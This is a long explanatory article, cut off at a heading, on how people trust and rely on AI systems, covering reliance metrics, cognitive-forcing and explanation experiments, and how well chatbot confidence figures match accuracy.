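# Trust and user understanding of AI systems: how designs show people bias and error

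## What trust in an AI system means and how it is measured

Researchers who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how people decide whether to depend on an AI system's output, and what happens when they decide badly. They work in psychology, engineering and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The research grew out of older work on autopilots and factory controllers, and now includes chatbots, medical image readers, credit scoring and generated video.

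AI systems produce right and wrong answers in much the same tone, and people often consult them because they don't know the answer. To benefit from a system without adopting its errors, users have to accept some answers and reject others. Designers have tried to help by showing users information such as reasons, confidence levels, sources or warnings. Judging whether this works requires a definition of a good result, and researchers only partly agree on one.

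### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system when it might be wrong or do harm. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust, through its accuracy, honesty and fairness in the task at hand. Reliance is what the user does with the output, whether they follow, change or reject it.

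Trust, trustworthiness and reliance do not always go together. A driver may think highly of a navigation app (trust) even though its maps are five years old (trustworthiness). Or she may think poorly of it and still follow its directions (reliance) because she is late and does not know the town.

Lee and See (2004) put these ideas in a sequence in *Trust in automation*, the review that gave the field much of its vocabulary. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so an operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. The definition of trust also includes risk, so it does not apply where a person has nothing at stake.

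Appropriate reliance means following an AI system when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, as when a traveller believes a chatbot that mistakenly says she doesn't need a visa, and learns of the error at the airport. Underreliance is rejecting correct output, as when a driver ignores an accurate warning about a closed road and gets stuck in traffic.

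Two tendencies help to produce these failures. Automation bias is deferring to a machine's advice even against one's own better judgement, as when a student who has spelled a name correctly lets the spelling checker change it. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, is avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err. Someone who deletes a weather app after one wrong forecast and judges by the sky instead will probably get wet more often. Other experiments have found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, so neither tendency is a fixed trait of users in general.

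### From autopilots to chatbots

Concern about misplaced trust predates modern AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the computer decision aids of the 1980s, whose users sometimes accepted plainly wrong or irrelevant advice. Accident investigators also found that some operators made the opposite mistake, ignoring information from their control systems. By 1987 the psychologist Muir had proposed a model for calibrating trust in decision aids.

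Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse." They traced much disuse to false alarms. When a fault is rare, most alarms are false, even from a sensitive system, and operators learn to ignore them. Designers cause this when they set the alarm without considering how rare the fault is. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

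Lee and See opened their review with cases of too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See proposed trust calibration, which means bringing a user's trust into line with the system's trustworthiness. Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommended showing a system's past performance, revealing its intermediate results and training operators in what it can and cannot do. They also thought that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes work better than a more capable one that users could not understand.

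Besides calibration on average, they wanted trust to have what they called resolution and specificity. Resolution means that trust changes noticeably when the system's capability changes. Specificity means that trust applies to particular functions and occasions. A user who trusts a chatbot on grammar but doubts it on legal deadlines has specific trust.

Lee and See report that in automation research, a small fault with unpredictable effects hurt trust more than a large, constant one, because operators could learn to work around the constant fault. This is also a concern for AI chatbots, whose errors are mostly unpredictable.

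AI tools also changed how people decide whether to rely on a system. An operator switches a controller on or off, whereas a chatbot user accepts or rejects one answer at a time. Schemmer and colleagues therefore redefined appropriate reliance in 2023 as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured this with objective data. They kept 22 studies out of 729 search results, most from 2023 to 2025.

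Designers have tried several ways of helping users tell the difference:

- Explanations give the user information about why the system produced an output, for instance by highlighting the part of an image that weighed most.
- Confidence displays tell the user how sure the system is.
- Cognitive forcing makes users think for themselves before they can accept the advice.
- Sources let the user check an answer against something outside the system.
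- Warnings and labels point out a known weakness, or disclose that the user is dealing with AI at all.
- Track records and training show where the system has done well and badly before.

None of these remedies is certain to work. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes from earlier experiments that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, and that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. In Raees and Papangelis's tally, cognitive forcing and second opinions helped, while several common forms of explanation made no difference to appropriate reliance.

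### Counting good and bad reliance

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, then sees an AI system's answers and may change their own. The person's first answers are right on 60 questions, and the AI's are right on 80.

| Who is right at first | Questions | What the person does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switches on 24 | 24 |
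| Only the person | 10 | Holds firm on 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 77 |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for such data. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, which here is 24 out of 30 times, or 0.8. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong, which here is 3 out of 10 times, or 0.3. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on both.

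The final score is 77. That beats the person's own 60, but it is below the 80 that the AI achieves alone, so the person would have done better to copy every answer. Perfect discrimination would give 90, because between them the person and the AI know the answer to 90 questions. The sum behind the score is

final score = 50 + 30 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance).

If relative AI reliance is 0.8, the person would have to keep their own answer in at least seven of the ten cases to do better than the AI.

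The rates also show how little this person distinguishes the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They switch to the AI's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. Someone who switched on the same number of disagreements, 31 of the 40, but chose them at random would average 75.5 correct answers, so the person's judgement about when to listen added only 1.5.

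Cruder measures miss this. The person's final answers match the AI's on 91 of the 100 questions, so the two seem to work well together. The overreliance figure also depends on the definition used. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice counts, which gives 17 out of 20. Under Schemmer's approach, only the cases where the person started out right count, which gives 7 out of 10. The 22 studies divide almost evenly between these two definitions, so a reader cannot safely compare overreliance figures from different papers.

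Both of Schemmer's rates require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies therefore made participants answer first, which chatbot users seldom do. Twenty of the studies also relied on lay participants. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize the field more broadly for neglecting realistic decisions.

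*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical experiments with more than 15,000 decisions. It reports 330 clinicians, although the four samples it describes add up to 314. In each experiment, the clinicians diagnosed a past case, saw an AI system's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. Overall, they agreed with the AI on 79% of cases, but the researchers classed only 51% as appropriate reliance. One large endoscopy experiment supplied most of the data behind both figures.

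The gap between agreement and appropriate reliance was widest among 12 radiologists reading knee scans, at 71% and 28%. The radiologists were right on 79% of the scans unaided and the AI was right on 80%, so much of the agreement existed before they saw any advice. They changed their diagnosis in about 6% of cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their wrong diagnosis; the odds of ignoring the correct advice were about seven times the odds of taking it. Wrong advice rarely misled them. This pattern is underreliance, which the agreement figure does not show.

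The 28% figure needs careful interpretation because it comes from a strict measure. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the researchers counted the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence then rose. A radiologist who was already at the top of the six-point confidence scale could not meet this condition. The finding that radiologists ignored useful corrections is firmer because it does not depend on confidence ratings.

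### Why questionnaires predict reliance poorly

Agreement records something people did, but much of the literature relies on asking people how they feel about the system, typically by having them rate statements on a scale. Campagner and colleagues did not collect such ratings, so their results cannot show whether ratings would have predicted the clinicians' behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily reveal appropriate reliance, but they did not calculate a correlation.

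The most direct evidence on how trust relates to dependence comes from research on automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so more trusting people did not necessarily depend on the automation more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, increasing it raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

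*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army laboratory study, tested 17 military aviators on a simulated cockpit task with optional automation. Neither their general propensity to trust technology nor their trust in this particular system, each measured by questionnaire, predicted how much they used it. They followed the system's prompts more often when their workload was high. A sample of 17 can easily miss a moderate relationship, so the study is limited evidence that trust does not predict reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes earlier studies of AI assistance in which a general propensity to trust also failed to predict reliance.

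However, in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But the correlations reported for the separate explanation groups were negative, which makes the pooled figure hard to interpret.

Ratings work better for comparing systems than for comparing people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's view. In a survey afterwards, students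 rated the always-right chatbot 4.1 out of 7 for reliability and the always-wrong one 2.5. Their behaviour differed in the same direction, as the always-right chatbot won them over on 95% of final questions and the always-wrong one on 61%.

Of these students, 61% accepted the assistant's answer even though they had just watched it fail four times in a row. Some of the effect comes from the design, because students felt unsure about the last question and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, seeing the assistant fail gave them limited protection against a fluent argument on the next question. Across the experiments, people learned to rely on good assistants more than bad ones only when they got feedback on the correct answers. Without feedback, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%.

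Attitude and behaviour diverge partly because other factors also affect behaviour. Lee and See list the effort of engaging the system, time pressure and the user's confidence in their own ability. Convenience also matters. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI less than human experts, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it more because asking it was socially easier.

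A second reason, which would hold even if everyone acted exactly as they felt, is that a trust rating sums up a whole system in one number, while appropriate reliance depends on judging each answer separately. In the worked example, a second person who also switches on 24 of the 30 but holds firm on all ten would score 84 instead of 77. Both people might give the AI five out of seven for trust, so the rating would not distinguish them.

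### Whether trust is the right goal

There are three positions on whether anyone should aim for trust if it predicts so little. The worked example is a useful test of each.

Some treat trust as a condition of adoption, since even a good system does no good if people distrust it and leave it unused. The paper mills and the radiologists who ignored sound corrections both support this view. Among the Army's aviators, task scores rose with the share of time that the automation was on. Lee and See point out that distrust also reinforces itself, because people who don't use a system never see evidence that might change their minds. The example supports the view too, because the person who scored 77 would have gained three points by trusting the AI blindly.

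But a person who trusts the system blindly also misses the ten questions that only they could answer, and blind trust in a worse system would be disastrous. Trust can also rise without any improvement in the product, so a company that measures its success by user trust can raise its score by changing how the product looks. Lee and See describe studies in which a formal photograph of the author, or a balanced page layout, made material seem more credible.

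Calibrated trust answers that objection. It treats too much trust and too little as equally real failures, and it ties the user's attitude to the system's performance, which the designer cannot fake. It also allows a higher score, since only a user who can tell good answers from bad ones can reach the 90 that neither party reaches alone. The feedback experiments of Jones and colleagues give some hope that people can learn. But users will not reach 90 just by knowing how good the system is overall. A person who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time, and nothing else about the question at hand, should follow it every time and will score 80. To gain the remaining ten points, the user needs some sign of which answers are bad. This is why Lee and See asked for resolution and specificity as well, and explanations and confidence displays are meant to provide that sign.

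The third position is that the field has made too much of trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The advice was correct and trust in it was well placed, but the question was wrong. The length of the path was not what mattered most, and waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

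Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, even if they don't know the probabilities. In a large-world problem, they don't know all the options or outcomes, and may not yet know what they want. Benk and Sokol hold that trust calibration suits small worlds and that researchers have applied it to large ones without checking its assumptions. It assumes that someone can say which output was correct and that the standard for judging is stable, although talking to an AI system may change the user's goals. It also assumes that the decision is already framed, so the user only has to accept or refuse the output. They prefer tools that help people work out their aims and choose how to decide, with delegation to the AI as only one option.

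Benk and Sokol claim less than their paper's title suggests, and they say outright that they do not consider trust irrelevant. They also respond to the argument that calibration only needs better mathematics, such as the framework that Guo and colleagues built on statistical decision theory in 2024. They answer that such a framework assumes known goals and an agreed best outcome, so it works only once the hard part of the decision is over. They concede that their own position has a difficulty, because people's tendency to judge by results makes it hard to evaluate a decision by its process. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the head injury, however sound the reasoning behind it.

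The strength of the argument depends on the task. The two reliance rates can be measured only when there is a known correct answer, as there is for a knee scan or a question about a visa. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about much of what generative AI produces. But large problems usually include smaller questions that do have correct answers. A tenant wondering whether to sue a landlord needs to think about what she wants from it, and she also needs the right filing deadline. If the chatbot gets the deadline wrong, ordinary overreliance will lose her the case. For the rest of her decision, Benk and Sokol may well be right that trust is the wrong thing to measure, but they offer an argument and no experiment, and it is still unknown whether people would decide better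 with the kind of tool they describe.

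## Making people think before they accept the AI's advice

Designers first hoped that explanations would help users notice when an AI system's reasons were bad and reject its answer. For example, a doctor who learned that a system had based its diagnosis on a smudge at the edge of the X-ray would know to look again. Several early studies seemed to support this, since people who saw explanations made better decisions than people working alone.

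In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in nearly all of those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. The explanations might therefore have helped only by persuading people to copy the AI. To test whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, the researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and those who passed a screening test either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who got AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

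The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% without explanations and 88% with them. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the AI highlighted the cheerful opening of a review, for instance, readers could easily stop there and miss the complaint at the end. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that people learned to ignore it.

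### Deciding first, waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, proposed that people seldom examine each explanation because it takes effort, and instead rely on a general impression of the AI's competence. Medicine already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to counter hasty judgement by making doctors stop before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted this idea to AI advice as cognitive forcing.

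Their participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing each time from a list of about ten. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix its accuracy at 75%. Its errors came from misreading the photograph. On a plate of chicken, rice and carrots, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots.

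The experiment compared six interfaces:

- In the version without AI, people saw only the meal and the two lists.
- In the plain explanation version, the AI's suggestions appeared at once, with the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour.
- A second explanation version added the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure.
- In the "update" version, people chose first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
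- In the "wait" version, a message that the AI was processing the image delayed the advice by 30 seconds.
- In the "on demand" version, people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The last three are the forcing designs. Each person used two interfaces, with twelve scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the twelve. The analysis covers 199 people.

On meals where the AI was wrong, people working without it found the main source of carbohydrates 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's explanations at once found it 8% of the time, and people with a forcing design 27%. Compared with showing explanations at once, forcing reduced overreliance on the AI for this choice from 64% to 48%, but people with forcing still did far worse on these meals than people who never saw the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives designers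 no reason to prefer one of them.

Over all the meals, right and wrong advice together, forcing made almost no difference. The published averages imply roughly these numbers of correct choices in every 100 meals:

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 meals where the AI was right | 30 | 54 | 50 |
| 25 meals where the AI was wrong | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| All 100 meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |

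Forcing people to think first led to about five more correct choices where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. People became more sceptical of all the advice but only slightly better at telling which advice to doubt. Forcing is still worthwhile, despite the lost correct choices, if following bad advice does more damage than ignoring good advice, as it might with a drug dose.

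### Who benefited and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but participants' ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, participants rated their desire to use the system often at 3.62 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the plain explanations. They rated their trust at 3.72 and 3.91, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants found the system more complex with forcing, but they did not find the task harder.

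The better evidence is that people who trusted and liked their interface more did worse when the AI was wrong. But this correlation could also arise because people who failed to notice the AI's errors had less reason to dislike the interface.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants into halves by score. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the higher-scoring half. In the lower-scoring half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. But the groups improved almost equally at the simpler task of finding the carbohydrates when the AI was wrong, one from 8% to 29% and the other from 9% to 26%. Oddly, the higher-scoring half liked and trusted the forcing designs less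 than the other designs, while the lower-scoring half rated both kinds about the same.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to predict violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from those recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a rival account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is a choice, though often not a conscious one. A user can follow the AI, check its answer, or do the task alone. Following the AI takes almost no effort but leads to a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. People check when the likely benefit outweighs the effort.

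In a simplified version, checking always catches an error and lets the user fix it. It then pays when

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (value of a right answer) > (cost of checking).

If the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking its advice is worth up to 10 cents of effort. Checking is worth only up to a fifth of a cent when a right answer earns one cent, so a sensible person won't bother.

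An explanation makes people more likely to check the AI's advice only if it reduces the effort of checking. It should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to verify, but have no effect when the task is easy or when reading the explanation takes as long as solving the problem.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. In some versions it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so users could catch the error by tracing the route.

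In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the highlighted route reduced overreliance. It made no difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium mazes, where they had expected an effect. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it themselves, and they relied on its wrong answers as much as when it gave no explanation. When the route turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody followed a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version.

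A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, rather than one cent, also reduced overreliance among 114 people. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay to see the explanation. They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

This account also fits the earlier failures. A beer review is easy to judge without help, and an argument about a logic question may be as hard to assess as the question itself. Forcing fits too, because it makes following the AI less convenient. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway gives up less by using the time to think. Both accounts predict that forcing works, so the meal experiment does not show which is right. The effect of the bonus suggests that overreliance is not a fixed habit. Buçinca and colleagues did not think it was, and they also wanted to raise people's motivation to think.

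If incentives matter this much, experiments on online workers may exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by hurrying and had no stake in the answer. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists medical diagnosis among the areas with evidence of automation bias, so expertise does not remove it.

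As Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, the mazes make explanations look more useful than they are, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A real system is more likely to highlight the pixels or words that influenced it most, and users can seldom tell from those whether the answer is right.

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further, objecting that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first and so may misdescribe what the AI computed. They would rather have qualified experts test the outputs. Their objection does not apply to the highlighted maze route, though, because a user can check the route against the walls however the AI arrived at it. This suggests that designers should judge an explanation more by whether it gives the user something to check than by whether it describes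 the AI's inner workings.

### Adapting explanations and pauses to trust

An explanation supporting the AI's answer tends to raise acceptance, which harms users who already accept too much but might help those who accept too little. Srinivasan and Thomason built on this in *Adjust for Trust* by varying the help a user gets according to how much they trust the assistant at that moment.

Participants answered 30 questions in a row. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group was laypeople answering school science questions, with 30 people in each version of the experiment. The other was doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms, with 20 in each version.

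Doctors' trust at the end of one question predicted their behaviour on the next. When they initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When they initially disagreed with a correct one, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across trust levels, the correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95, far stronger than the links between questionnaires and reliance in most other research. One reason is that these users rated a particular assistant moments before using it again. Another is that the researchers averaged many decisions at each trust level, which hides much of the variation between people.

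Srinivasan and Thomason then tried three kinds of help:

- When trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its answer. At those moments underreliance fell by 13 to 31%, depending on the task.
- When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Overreliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23%, and final accuracy rose by 8 to 20%.
- When trust was above 8, users in another version had to wait ten seconds before making their final choice. This also reduced overreliance.

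Showing explanations on every question worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A delay that gave users no reason to think did not help either. When trust was low, some users saw a ten-second message that the AI was thinking before they got its answer, and their decisions did not improve.

These gains came on top of one form of cognitive forcing, since everyone in the experiment had to decide first. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before users could answer, which may account for some of the gains.

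The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, in place of the simulated assistant. At moments of very low or very high trust, laypeople's accuracy was 68% with adapted explanations and 58% without them. But the system had to ask users to rate their trust after every question. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of past answers, their best estimates correlated with the reported ratings at only about 0.5 and were poor at identifying very low or very high trust. Most real users would also not learn the correct answer after each decision. High trust is also sometimes justified, and if the AI is much better than the user at the task, a pause and a list of doubts may lead the user to reject a good answer.

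### Warnings in advance and evidence on the spot

A simpler approach is to tell people about a system's weaknesses once, before they start. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people from a representative British sample, who assessed an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Everyone got an introduction to the system, and one group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's verdict on the same mole. Participants then rated their trust in the AI's judgement on 15 cases.

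The warning had a small and inconsistent effect. It changed how well participants' case-by-case trust matched the system's performance on three of six measures, compared with a group that got the least information. It had no reliable effect on scores from a general trust questionnaire. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out which of the AI's verdicts were correct.

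Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Differences between the five sets of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introductions for about 3%. Much of that gap could be an artefact, because the AI performed better on some sets than on others. People who gave every set the same trust rating would still look well calibrated on some sets and badly calibrated on others. In the trust ratings, the sets accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions for another 5.4%.

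Information specific to each question has shown more promise. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. On the questions that tested adoption of advice, a human team agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have given 78%, so these players beat the AI, unlike the meal planners.

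Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switching. If a question asks for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, a player can check the arithmetic when the explanation is "Nitrogen, because boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9", but not when it is "nitrogen fits the description best". The cost-benefit account would predict this result.

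The study was observational, so the explanations with clues may simply have accompanied easier questions. Players attributed only 4% of their revised answers to an explanation, and more than half to agreement between the AIs. They were drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's words, although clear reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. They might therefore also be persuaded by a chatbot that quotes the question but reasons badly.

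### Whether people will put up with the effort

A practical objection to these designs is that people use AI to save effort. If an interface keeps making them think, they may click through without reading or switch to a product that doesn't. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing people to think first made automation bias worse, and connects this effect with alert fatigue among doctors, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

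This problem gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. With the 75% accurate meal planner, three in four interruptions come before good advice, but with a system that is right 98% of the time, 49 in 50 do. Users would learn to ignore the interruptions, as operators do with frequent false alarms.

The added effort need not be unpleasant if designers choose the right step. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to people's mental load. Doing both was no better and may have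 been worse. Yet people found it more helpful to consider a different step, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to help. Based on the figures from the meal experiment, this could keep most of the five correct choices that forcing gained and avoid most of the four it lost. The system would need some sign that a decision is risky. Srinivasan and Thomason used the user's trust as that sign. High stakes could be another. For example, a bank's chatbot could ask the user for a second look before a large transfer but not before showing a balance.

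A third approach uses the AI's own confidence, and Bansal and colleagues tested it on their reviews. For the half of the reviews on which the AI was least confident, it also highlighted the words that pointed to the opposite answer. This half contained seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews, so low confidence was a good guide to where the AI was likely to be wrong. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI's answer was not enough, since they still had to find the right one themselves. Bansal and colleagues did not make people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and doing so for the low-confidence half might have worked better.

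## Telling chatbot users how sure the answer is

A chatbot can also show its confidence in each answer with a figure, such as "85% confident", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". Whether this helps depends first on confidence calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers marked 85%, about 85 in 100 should be correct.

Suppose a chatbot labels each of 100 answers 85% likely to be right, and a user accepts them all. She expects 15 errors, but if only 60 of the answers are right, she gets 40. The inflated figure also discourages her from checking. If a right answer is worth a dollar to her and a check costs 25 cents, checking is worthwhile at the actual 40% chance of error, but not at the 15% chance the label implies.

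A well-calibrated confidence figure may not help a user decide which answers to check. If a chatbot marks each of 100 answers 85% and gets 85 right, its calibration is perfect, but a user with time for 20 checks has to choose them at random and will find about three of the 15 errors. Suppose another chatbot, also right 85 times, marks 20 answers 40% and the other 80 answers 96%. If 12 of the first group and three of the second are wrong, its calibration is almost as good, and checking the 20 doubtful answers finds 12 of the 15 errors. To be useful, confidence figures have to be roughly accurate on average and tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

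### Where the figure comes from

The language models behind chatbots write an answer piece by piece, computing a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Developers can turn these probabilities into a confidence figure. But *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out that a high probability reflects what sounds plausible given the training data, not verified fact. A common misconception can therefore score high, while a true sentence can score low because there are several ways to put it. After "This drug may cause", for example, the probability may be split between "drowsiness", "sleepiness" and "tiredness". Outside developers often cannot use this method because commercial interfaces usually do not provide the probabilities, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025).

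A second method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, was about as accurate on the same questions but reached that level of agreement less often, and was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did. These models date from 2025, but a smaller check on three later Claude models from Anthropic also found high agreement on wrong answers.

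Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly exposes errors that vary between attempts, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Asking a different company's chatbot may also miss such a mistake, since Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models tend to pick the same wrong answers.

The third method is to have the model state its own confidence. This is easy to do with any chatbot, but the figures are often too high. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, prompted the chatbots of the time to express confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models asked for a percentage give close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Training may be part of the cause. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*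 (2026) cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for preferred outputs. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also found that the people whose preferences developers use in training tend to rate text lower when it expresses uncertainty.

Stated confidence can still be informative. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. When confidence was instead measured by agreement with three further attempts, the figure was only 77 to 79%, and all three attempts agreed with six of the 17 wrong answers. This is a good result for stated confidence, but it rests on those 17 errors and shows only how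 well the figures rank answers. Answers marked 85% may rank correctly above answers marked 70% even if they are actually right only 60% and 20% of the time, respectively.

The figures also depend on how one asks for them. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, the confidence in the same answer moved by four to eight percentage points on average, enough to move between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 80%. Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or word probabilities are better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the better method can change with how they measure it, even when the answers are identical. A user who sees "85%" cannot tell which method produced it, or how well that method works on the kind of question she asked.

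### What people take "confidence" to mean

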